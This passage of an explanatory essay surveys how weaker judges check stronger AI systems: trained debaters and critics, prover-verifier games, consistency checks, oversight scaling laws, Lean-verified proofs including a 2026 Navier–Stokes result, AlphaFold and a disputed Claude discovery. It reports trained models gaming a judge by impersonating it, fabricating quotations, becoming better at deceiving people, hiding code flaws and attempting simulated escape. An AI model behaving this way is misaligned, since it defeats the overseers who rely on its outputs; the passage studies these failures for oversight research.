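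The researchers also trained Alice without Bob. She learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, for instance by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, she was doing this in nearly every solution, and the judge was accepting more answers even though fewer were right. When Bob was included, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained her against the real answers.

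Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials he won almost every time by writing very long criticisms, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable. Replies had made no difference in Elasky's experiment, but the critic there had not been trained to win.

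The gap in ability was small here too. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, not far below Alice's best. The paper warns that people overseeing a superhuman system may face different kinds of failure. It also reports that Bob learned only slowly when the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it was on. A stubborn or inconsistent judge was not easy to persuade, even when Bob knew the right answer.

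### Training a system to be checkable

Researchers can also train the system itself to write solutions that a weaker reader can check, instead of adding a critic. The method goes back to a game that Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2021, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to school mathematics problems with known answers. The goal was a verifier that accepts a helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects any incorrect solution from a dishonest prover of the same type.

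The prover was a large language model and the verifier a smaller one. They trained in rounds:

1. The verifier studies solutions from earlier rounds, some correct and some not, and learns to predict which are correct.
2. The researchers tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", with equal probability.
3. A helpful prover earns more for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. A sneaky prover earns more for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
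4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training material, and the next round begins.

The rewards must follow two rules. A solution that fits the prover's role must earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a more convincing one must earn more. For example, a helpful prover could receive one point plus the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for a correct answer and nothing for an incorrect one. The prover then can't increase its reward by writing a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

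The sneaky prover provides a steady supply of wrong answers that look right, which ordinary work with a strong system lacks. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although only the small verifier had influenced how the prover wrote. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the training had also made that prover better at deceiving people.

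Training for legibility limited the gain in accuracy. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved the most problems, but people found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover was less accurate than that one but more accurate than the model both had started from. Kirchner and colleagues call the gap in accuracy between the two trained provers a legibility tax. Miller and colleagues expected friendly chess oracles to face a similar trade-off.

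An orderly format is not enough to help the checker. In one version of the 2026 experiment with Alice and Bob, Kenton and colleagues used no critic and told Alice to write short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked at a lower level than in ordinary training and then fell quickly. The format apparently did nothing to stop her from exploiting the judge.

It is unclear how far checkability training would extend beyond school mathematics. The people in the study could presumably have solved the problems themselves with more time, so the time limit created much of the gap. The training also needs an answer key, which nobody has for problems that humans cannot solve. One could train a model on problems with known answers and hope that it also writes clearly about harder ones. But the verifier is trained only against certain provers, and a much stronger one might find new ways to mislead it. Some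 results, such as a quiet bishop move, may also have no short argument to support them.

### Contradictions

A judge can sometimes find an error without understanding the answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that cannot all be right. One of their examples is a language model's forecasts of a sports record. A record can't get worse, so if the model predicts a better record for one year than for a later year, a judge can tell that at least one forecast is wrong without waiting for the actual results.

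They also tested a chess engine, which sometimes gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. For example, once neither side can castle, a position and its left-to-right mirror image are equivalent because every move in one has a counterpart in the other. If an engine evaluates the position at +0.4 pawns and its mirror image at −0.4, at least one evaluation is wrong by 0.4 pawns or more. A beginner can test even the strongest engine in the world this way, because the test doesn't require knowing the true value.

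Forced moves allow a similar test. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it, apart from the effect of searching one move deeper. The gap in ability doesn't matter for such tests, because the judge checks two answers against a rule about how they must be related, without having to judge either one.

However, a contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing the test also proves little, because a program that evaluated every position at 0.0 would never contradict itself. An engine that misjudges a fortress will usually misjudge its mirror image too. If an engine misjudged 100 positions and made the same mistake in the mirror images of 90 of them, the test could expose at most 10 of those errors. A programmer could guarantee a perfect score by having the engine turn every position to a standard orientation before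 evaluating it, but this would not fix its other mistakes.

The test is therefore most useful for deciding where to look. An expert with a few hours could start with the positions where the engine's evaluations are inconsistent. Chater and Myers's advice to compare an AI system's answers to related questions is an informal version of this test. Fluri and colleagues show that such comparisons can work even where people can't judge the answers.

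### How the odds change with the gap

Most of these studies involve only a few pairs of judges and systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how success depends on the size of the gap between judge and system. They had many language models play games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent called Houdini. They used the results to give each model two Elo ratings for each game, one as guard and one as Houdini. The guard's chance of winning can then be calculated from the difference between its rating and Houdini's, using the same formula as in chess.

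They compared these ratings with a general rating for each model, based on which models' answers people prefer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off. Skill would level off, for example, in a counting game where two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, so once a model has discovered this, being more intelligent no longer helps.

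In the more realistic games, the straight lines had very different slopes. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained nothing overall on the main set of questions, probably because they argued against each other. When one model (the attacker) hid a flaw in a program and another (the guard) had to find it, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did. This was because stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked, although their working flaws were no harder to detect.

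Engels and colleagues used these lines to study a plan for supervising much stronger systems in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next stage, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. With the best number of stages, they estimate the following chances of success across a gap of 400 points in general rating:

| Game | The guard's task | Chance of success |
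|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but it also has the highest success rate from guessing, since a judge who picks at random between two answers would be right in half of all single debates.

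The effect of dividing a gap into stages is easier to see in a made-up case. Suppose that both slopes are 1, so that a point of general rating is worth a point in the game, and that a guard is 400 points better at the game than an equally capable Houdini. Applying the formula at each stage gives:

| Total gap | Chance of success in one stage | Best number of stages | Chance of success with that number |
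|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 points | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,600 points | 0.1% | 8 | 11% |

Small stages help a great deal when the gap is wide, but the overall chance still falls. If the guard starts with no advantage, small stages reduce the chance further, from 9% in one stage to 6% in two across a 400-point gap.

These estimates assume that the lines continue beyond the models Engels and colleagues tested, although under their own theory such lines eventually go flat. If guards reach their limit before Houdinis do, success will fall faster than the formula predicts. The ratings also can't be compared with chess ratings, so 400 points here is not equivalent to half the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish. No people took part in the games, and human experts will not become more capable with each new generation of models. In a plan like this, they could check only the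 first stage directly and would then have to trust each model's judgement of the next.

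## Machine proofs in mathematics

Most of the methods in the last section work less well as the gap in ability between the system and its judge grows. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It applies the same rules to a student's exercise as to a proof that no person could have found.

### A one-line theorem

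Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a theorem small enough to show how this works. If *x* is a real number and *x* ≥ −1, then *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0. In Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the results below, one can state it like this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1
```

The first pair of brackets declares that *x* is a real number, the second names the assumption *h*, and the claim follows the last colon.

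The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)² × (*x* + 1). A square is never negative, *x* + 1 isn't negative because *x* is at least −1, and the product of two such numbers can't be negative. Lean stores an argument like this as a proof term, an expression in which earlier theorems take other proofs as inputs. The theorem about products takes a proof that each factor isn't negative. The first proof comes from a theorem about squares and the second from *h*.

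A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each input in the proof term is exactly what the theorem requires. If the author had supplied a fact about *x* + 2 where the theorem needed one about *x* + 1, the kernel would reject the term. The term is a certificate in the sense used earlier. The kernel can be small, at several thousand lines of code, because it never has to find a proof. It also doesn't matter who wrote the term. A language model that misunderstands the mathematics will produce terms that the kernel rejects, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug. Programmers have written other kernels for Lean, so users can check the same proof with a second program.

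The kernel can't check whether the theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose somebody declares *x* a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and drops the original assumption about *x*, which every natural number satisfies anyway. Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem is now empty, because no natural number is negative and Lean even defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Or a typing error might add the assumption *x* < −1 to the original one. No number meets both conditions, so anything follows, including 0 = 1. Both versions are valid theorems, and only a person who knows what the author wanted can see that they are useless.

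A reader also has to know which axioms the proof uses. Lean's mathematical library relies on three standard axioms, but an author can add others, including the claim being proved. The keyword "sorry" also makes Lean accept a gap in a proof, with a warning. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so this check is quick.

Someone who has read the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms doesn't need to read the proof to know that the theorem is true, but still doesn't know whether an accompanying proof in English is correct. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a wrong proof of the theorem above, with the factors (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked GPT-6 Astra to translate it into Lean. (At *x* = 0 these factors give −1, while the expression equals 1.) The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, which compiled. A user who saw only that result would have concluded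 that the wrong argument was sound.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of which was done by his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

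The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but had not been able to check all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

The referees were specialists who had set out to find mistakes. Their 99% was an honest estimate, but nobody could tell how reliable it was, because there was no set of similar proofs, some of them wrong, on which to test their judgement. Hales wanted to make an estimate unnecessary, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in formal language. A team finished it in August 2014 using two other proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. They worked from a reorganised version of the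 argument that Hales had prepared for the purpose, so their result certifies the theorem but isn't a line-by-line check of what the referees had read.

Tymoczko objected that no person could survey the four-colour proof, and the same objection applies to this proof. But a person devised the strategy, and Gamburd (2026) points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that one person could explain it to another.

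### Ten thousand agents and a whirlpool

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a flow that breaks down. The company describes the work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September it set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems. The agents were copies of the model that could exchange messages and run code. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can break down. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result,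 and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem and produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. The result was a 166-page manuscript, on the order of a millionth of everything the agents had written, and 616,000 lines of Lean.

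### Did it answer the question?

An outside force pushes the fluid in the flow that OpenAI's agents found. Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* stated that the prize specifies the unforced version, which would mean that the result does not solve the prize problem. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* reported that the Clay Institute accepts four kinds of answer and that two of them allow a force.

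The Institute's official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, settles the matter. It asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What one has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats in space | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Smooth and fading quickly | Some start and some force allow no smooth flow for all time |
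| D | A pattern that repeats in space | Smooth and fading quickly | The same |

IMOW's *The Navier Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2023) also includes the force in its restatement of statement C, and it was written three years before anyone had a stake in the answer. Free Press Journal was therefore wrong, and a reader can find this out without knowing any fluid mechanics.

*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) sets out OpenAI's theorem, which then has to be compared with statement C. In the theorem, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on a limited region for a limited time, the energy stays finite, and the top speed grows without bound as the time approaches 1. There is a small gap between this and statement C, because the theorem exhibits one flow that breaks down, while C says that no flow with the same start and force stays smooth. To close the gap,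 one has to show that a second flow that stays smooth can't exist. The usual way is to prove that two solutions are identical until the breakdown, and OpenAI's Lean code contains estimates for a pair of solutions that look designed for this.

The formal version of a claim like C needs one more check. If the definition of "solution" mistakenly required something impossible, "no solution exists" would be trivially true. A reader could test for this by asking for a proof that a fluid at rest, with no force on it, counts as a solution. None of these checks requires reading the 616,000 lines, because the kernel has already confirmed that the lemmas lead to the final statement.

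OpenAI's result thus answers the question as the Institute posed it. According to Hindustan Times, most mathematicians had been interested in a fluid with no outside force acting on it. The question remains open for that case.

### Who deserves the credit

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published proofs that three simpler sets of equations, the last of them the Euler equations, can break down under a smooth force. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had worked on this for almost a year with AI models from both companies, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. The proofs build on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed by hand.

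Buckmaster accused OpenAI of turning to the problem only after it heard of the pair's work, and of twice asking him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the sessions in which the pair stored their drafts, and says he got no answer. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, and recognises their priority on the forced Euler equations. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't entirely rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products improved its models.

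Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from what is public. The answer doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect what we can conclude from the episode about the model's ability. A chess player who knows that a position contains a forced mate finds it much more easily than one who reaches the same position in a game, and learning that a forced flow can be made to break down would help the model in the same way. OpenAI says it gave the forced and unforced versions to separate groups of agents from the start.

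### Correct, and hard to learn from

Two weeks after the announcement, few mathematicians doubted the result. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof is correct. Gamburd mentioned a rebuild of the code and an audit of its axioms, reported on 17 September. He also wrote that, as far as was publicly known, no human had read the full manuscript.

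Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". The paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. He and 24 other Fields medallists signed a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

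Machine help doesn't have to lead to this. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge's own proof passed Lean while its English text was barely readable. They then began to work through the proof step by step and rewrite it, but hadn't finished when they published. Even so, according to Gamburd, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour on the telephone.

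Few people can follow the manuscript, and verifying the Lean code is not the same as verifying the manuscript, because Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. One lemma bounds the size of a function using the derivatives of another function. The manuscript requires four more derivatives of the second function than of the first, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. Elsewhere, a bound on a pressure term has a different form and a different proof in Lean.

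The first discrepancy seems harmless. The manuscript's argument depends on a sum over the points of a flat grid, in which a point at distance *n* contributes about 1/*n*³. The number of points at that distance is proportional to *n*, so together they contribute about 1/*n*², and the sum over all distances is finite. The Lean proof uses the fifth derivative to reduce each point's contribution to about 1/*n*⁴. The functions involved have derivatives of every order, so the fifth always exists. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the manuscript needs the same refereeing as any other paper because the kernel never checked it. They don't claim that it contains an error. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), another result obtained with AI, includes a notice that its Lean proof follows the written one at some steps and departs from it at others.

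They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every text in mathematical English into a formal language. The result covers all possible texts, however ambiguous, so, like the theorems about chess on enormous boards, it doesn't show that any particular lemma is hard to translate.

### What a human rewriting adds

Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai produced the first thorough rewriting. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructed the whirlpool at the centre of the proof, and *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completed the argument in November. The two parts total more than 280 pages. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics and call OpenAI's work a major advance.

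With their version, a reader can check some of the public claims directly. Let λ be a length that shrinks to zero as the breakdown approaches. The core of the whirlpool has a radius proportional to λ, a length proportional to λ^(1−δ) and a speed proportional to λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a fixed number below 1/200. Energy is proportional to the square of the speed times the volume, so it varies as

λ^(−2−2δ) × λ² × λ^(1−δ) = λ^(1−3δ),

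which goes to zero with λ. When the radius has shrunk to a hundredth, the speed has risen about a hundredfold and the energy of the core has fallen to about a hundredth. This is how the speed can become infinite without infinite energy. (OpenAI compares the whirlpool to spaghetti because it gets longer relative to its width. By these formulas, the ratio grows by at most about 2% in the same time.)

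The whirlpool satisfies the equations only if something supplies a transfer of momentum that becomes infinite at the end. A force applied from outside would have to become infinite too, which statement C forbids, so the proof uses fine, rapid ripples in the fluid itself. The velocity in a ripple averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on the square of the velocity, which doesn't average to zero. For instance, over a full cycle cos *x* averages 0 while cos² *x* averages ½.

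Doubling the height of a ripple quadruples the momentum it transfers, but the transfer is never negative, whatever the height. Two families of ripples that push in different directions can therefore supply only a push between those directions. Much of Part I is about shaping the whirlpool so that the push it lacks falls in this range. Further corrections are still needed, possibly in any direction, and the proof makes them by adjusting the heights of existing ripples. If a ripple's height changes from 1 to 1 + ε, the transfer changes by about 2ε, which can be positive or negative.

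A specialist who understands this can ask which other equations have room for such ripples, a question nobody could have asked from the kernel's result alone. The rewriting is also some evidence that the manuscript is sound, since Lei and Ren went through the construction in detail. However, their preprint is not a line-by-line check, because they replaced several steps with simpler ones, and it is not a referee's report.

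The Clay Institute hasn't made a decision. According to MathWorld, the Institute still lists the problem as active, though on 11 September it described the problem as "apparently" settled and said it would evaluate the work and assign credit under its usual rules. Those rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem*. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

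### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model tried about 4,000 problems. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. A panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to release the work but has not endorsed the findings.

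Many of the proofs come with Lean versions, but OpenAI expects problems in some of the others, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about 50% of the results had appeared without full verification, so presumably about half have a complete formal proof.

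OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting some of the proofs and clarifying assumptions in others. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is not an error rate because it counts only problems found in the first days. OpenAI says its own audit found them, so the figure tells us little about how many errors outside experts would catch.

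The evidence about outside readers is only anecdotal so far. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in The Conversation that a senior colleague had tried to read the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that he found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Lee also gave one of the prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, whose response described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Neither reaction shows that the result in question is wrong, because the colleague could not follow the argument and a weaker model would be expected to reject a surprising proof whether it was right or wrong.

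The release is so large that, if a specialist needs a month for each manuscript, reviewing all of it would take 60 years of work. A formal proof reduces the task to reading a statement and its definitions, which might take an afternoon, so results without one take much longer to judge. They are also the most likely to contain mistakes such as a wrong sign, which would never pass a kernel's check.

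### Answers and understanding

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of that job. He thought the unease about the four-colour proof came from people wanting a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

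Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Thurston did not think it was exhausted. He blamed the formidable style in which he and others had written up the results, and his own assumption that his colleagues wanted answers, when they mostly wanted to understand the subject themselves. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent far more time explaining how he thought, and many people joined him.

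If Thurston was right, a correct proof that nobody understands could leave a field worse off, because it removes a reason for people to work there and gives them nothing to build on. Tao has a similar worry. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, he had hoped AI would serve mathematicians as the microscope serves biologists, but he fears that companies are using it to produce answers without insight into why an approach worked. He adds that companies rarely publish their models' failed attempts, which often lead to later discoveries. In the Navier–Stokes case, those attempts presumably account for most of the 130 billion tokens.

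A verified theorem is useful before anyone understands its proof. Many papers in number theory prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. A formal proof of the hypothesis would establish all of those results, even if nobody could follow it. The Navier–Stokes result already has a use of this kind. Anyone who believes they have proved statement A, that an unforced flow stays smooth, can check whether their argument would also work with a smooth force. If it would, it must contain a mistake. Knowing whether a statement is true also helps mathematicians decide what to work on.

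The two views differ mainly on whether understanding will follow once the answer is known, and less on how valuable that understanding is. In this case it began to follow within weeks, but Lei and Ren were working on an exceptionally famous theorem. Explaining the later ones among the 372 families would bring less recognition, and explaining all of them would take 124 person-years if each needed two experts for two months.

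It is too early to say whether mathematicians will leave the subject as they left foliations, but the first signs suggest they will not. Within days of the announcement, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* reworked an exact solution from 1998 in the new proof's coordinates. In October, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) announced a breakdown in the equation for flow through porous material. Buckmaster and Alpöge had treated this equation along with two others, but the new result uses no outside force.

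## Checking machine claims by experiment in the natural sciences

Lean's kernel can certify a claim about every real number, whereas an experiment covers only the cases somebody tried. But an experiment can test a claim that nobody knows how to prove, and the person who runs it doesn't need to know where the claim came from.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists often measure the shape by firing X-rays through a crystal of the protein. A detector records thousands of spots of different brightness. Working out the shape from these spots also requires the phase of each wave (where its peaks and troughs fall), which the detector can't record. But a computer can easily calculate the spots that a proposed shape would produce, and anyone can compare these with the real ones.

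Andrei Lupas and his colleagues in Tübingen had X-ray data for one protein but had tried for about ten years to solve its structure without success. In 2020 they received a prediction from AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and solved the structure in half an hour. They couldn't have followed the network's calculation, but they could check the result against their own data.

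The researchers take the missing phases from the proposed shape, which biases the resulting picture towards that shape, even if the shape is wrong. To detect this bias, crystallographers set aside 5–10% of the spots, adjust the structure to fit the others, and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside.

A contest called CASP tests prediction programs on proteins whose structures experimenters have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, compared with 2.8 for the next best program. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.)

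AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well its predicted surroundings would match a measured structure. To measure the match, researchers calculate the percentage of distances from that amino acid to its neighbours that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then average the four percentages. If they are 75%, 90%, 95% and 100%, the match scores 90.

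Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with measured structures in a 2023 article, which shows how much the score is worth:

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share of positions wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

With this table, a biologist can tell the good parts of a prediction from the bad without understanding the network. The score works like a separate track record for easy and hard cases, which is more information than a chess player gets from an evaluation of +0.4. But one position in ten in the highest band is still badly wrong, and a biologist can't tell which ones from the score. Some of the disagreement between prediction and experiment isn't due to AlphaFold's errors, since two measurements of the same protein in different crystals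 typically differ by about 0.6 ångströms.

The score can also mislead when a protein has more than one shape. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold in 2022 on proteins that switch between two measured folds. In 94% of cases its predictions captured one fold and missed the other, and its confidence scores were moderate to high for 74% of the amino acids in the switching regions. A biologist who measured only the predicted fold would have found that the prediction was right and the confidence seemed justified. To find the other fold, she would have had to measure the protein under the conditions in which it switches. Newer versions of AlphaFold may do better, but a match with one measurement would still support the prediction only under the conditions of that measurement.

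### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Sometimes the experiment is too expensive to run, and researchers have to use a simulation instead. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave stretches one arm and shrinks the other very slightly, which changes how the returning light combines. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; journal version 2025) describes a computer search for better detector layouts.

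Their program, Urania, is an optimiser rather than a language model. It starts with thousands of arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, each described by up to 463 numbers, and adjusts the numbers to improve the simulated sensitivity. For comparison, the researchers optimised more than 50 settings of LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, for the same task, so a design could beat it only by having a better layout. They report 50 designs that did, although their breakdown by purpose adds up to 59.

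The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It would detect collisions 4.1 times as far away, and so in 4.1³ ≈ 69 times the volume of space.

Anyone with the simulator can verify the sensitivity, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. When the researchers scored the designs at too few frequencies, Urania found detectors with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies, so the researchers increased the number to 100. They then simplified three designs for closer study and found that random motion in the mirror coatings, called thermal noise, was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors. To fix this, they optimised the designs again with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. They caught both problems because they knew what a real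 detector has to cope with. Nobody has built any of the designs, so they may have other problems that the researchers missed.

Krenn and colleagues explain these three designs in detail. A program simplified the designs by removing every part that made little difference to the sensitivity, and the researchers finished the simplification by hand. The all-purpose detector relies largely on a technique that physicists had already proposed for cancelling quantum noise. The supernova detector bounces light between mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which move under the light's pressure and amplify the signal about a thousandfold. The researchers tested this explanation by making the simulated mirrors infinitely heavy, so that light couldn't move them, and the amplification disappeared.

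The third design, for neutron-star collisions, was the least intuitive. To get a version simple enough to explain, the researchers gave up half of the original's sensitivity, so the simpler version would see only an eighth of the volume of space. Their explanation does not cover why the original is twice as sensitive. This resembles the legibility tax on mathematics solutions, except that a physicist could still build and use the original.

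The researchers published the remaining designs in an online collection for other physicists to study. In most of the designs they examined, lasers enter the arms from the side, an unusual feature whose workings they can explain. They say that nobody has worked through the others yet, but they don't claim that those designs are beyond human understanding.

### An enzyme system with two discoverers

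A measurement can confirm that something exists without showing what it does or who found it first. All three questions came up in September 2026 over a finding in the DNA of jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

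*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search through more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude examined the enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One of the 20 had a partner gene of unknown purpose and, beside the enzyme's gene, a row of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, also contains a row of repeats.

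Biologists had overlooked the repeats, although the genome of one such virus had been public since 2021. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that the researchers who published that genome had identified the enzyme but had not described the repeats or the partner gene. Once somebody points to the repeats, any biologist can open the file and count them.

The next claim needed laboratory data. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, found that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in separate pieces. This shows that the repeats are active, but not what they are for. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council the finding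 "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", but no experiment so far has shown the system editing anything.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed the last claim, that Claude made the discovery on its own. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that the finding matched his team's work, which they had been sharing with Claude. He says that he identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published them. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he said that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also rejects the comparison with CRISPR and classifies the enzymes as retrons, a known type that makes DNA from an RNA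 template.

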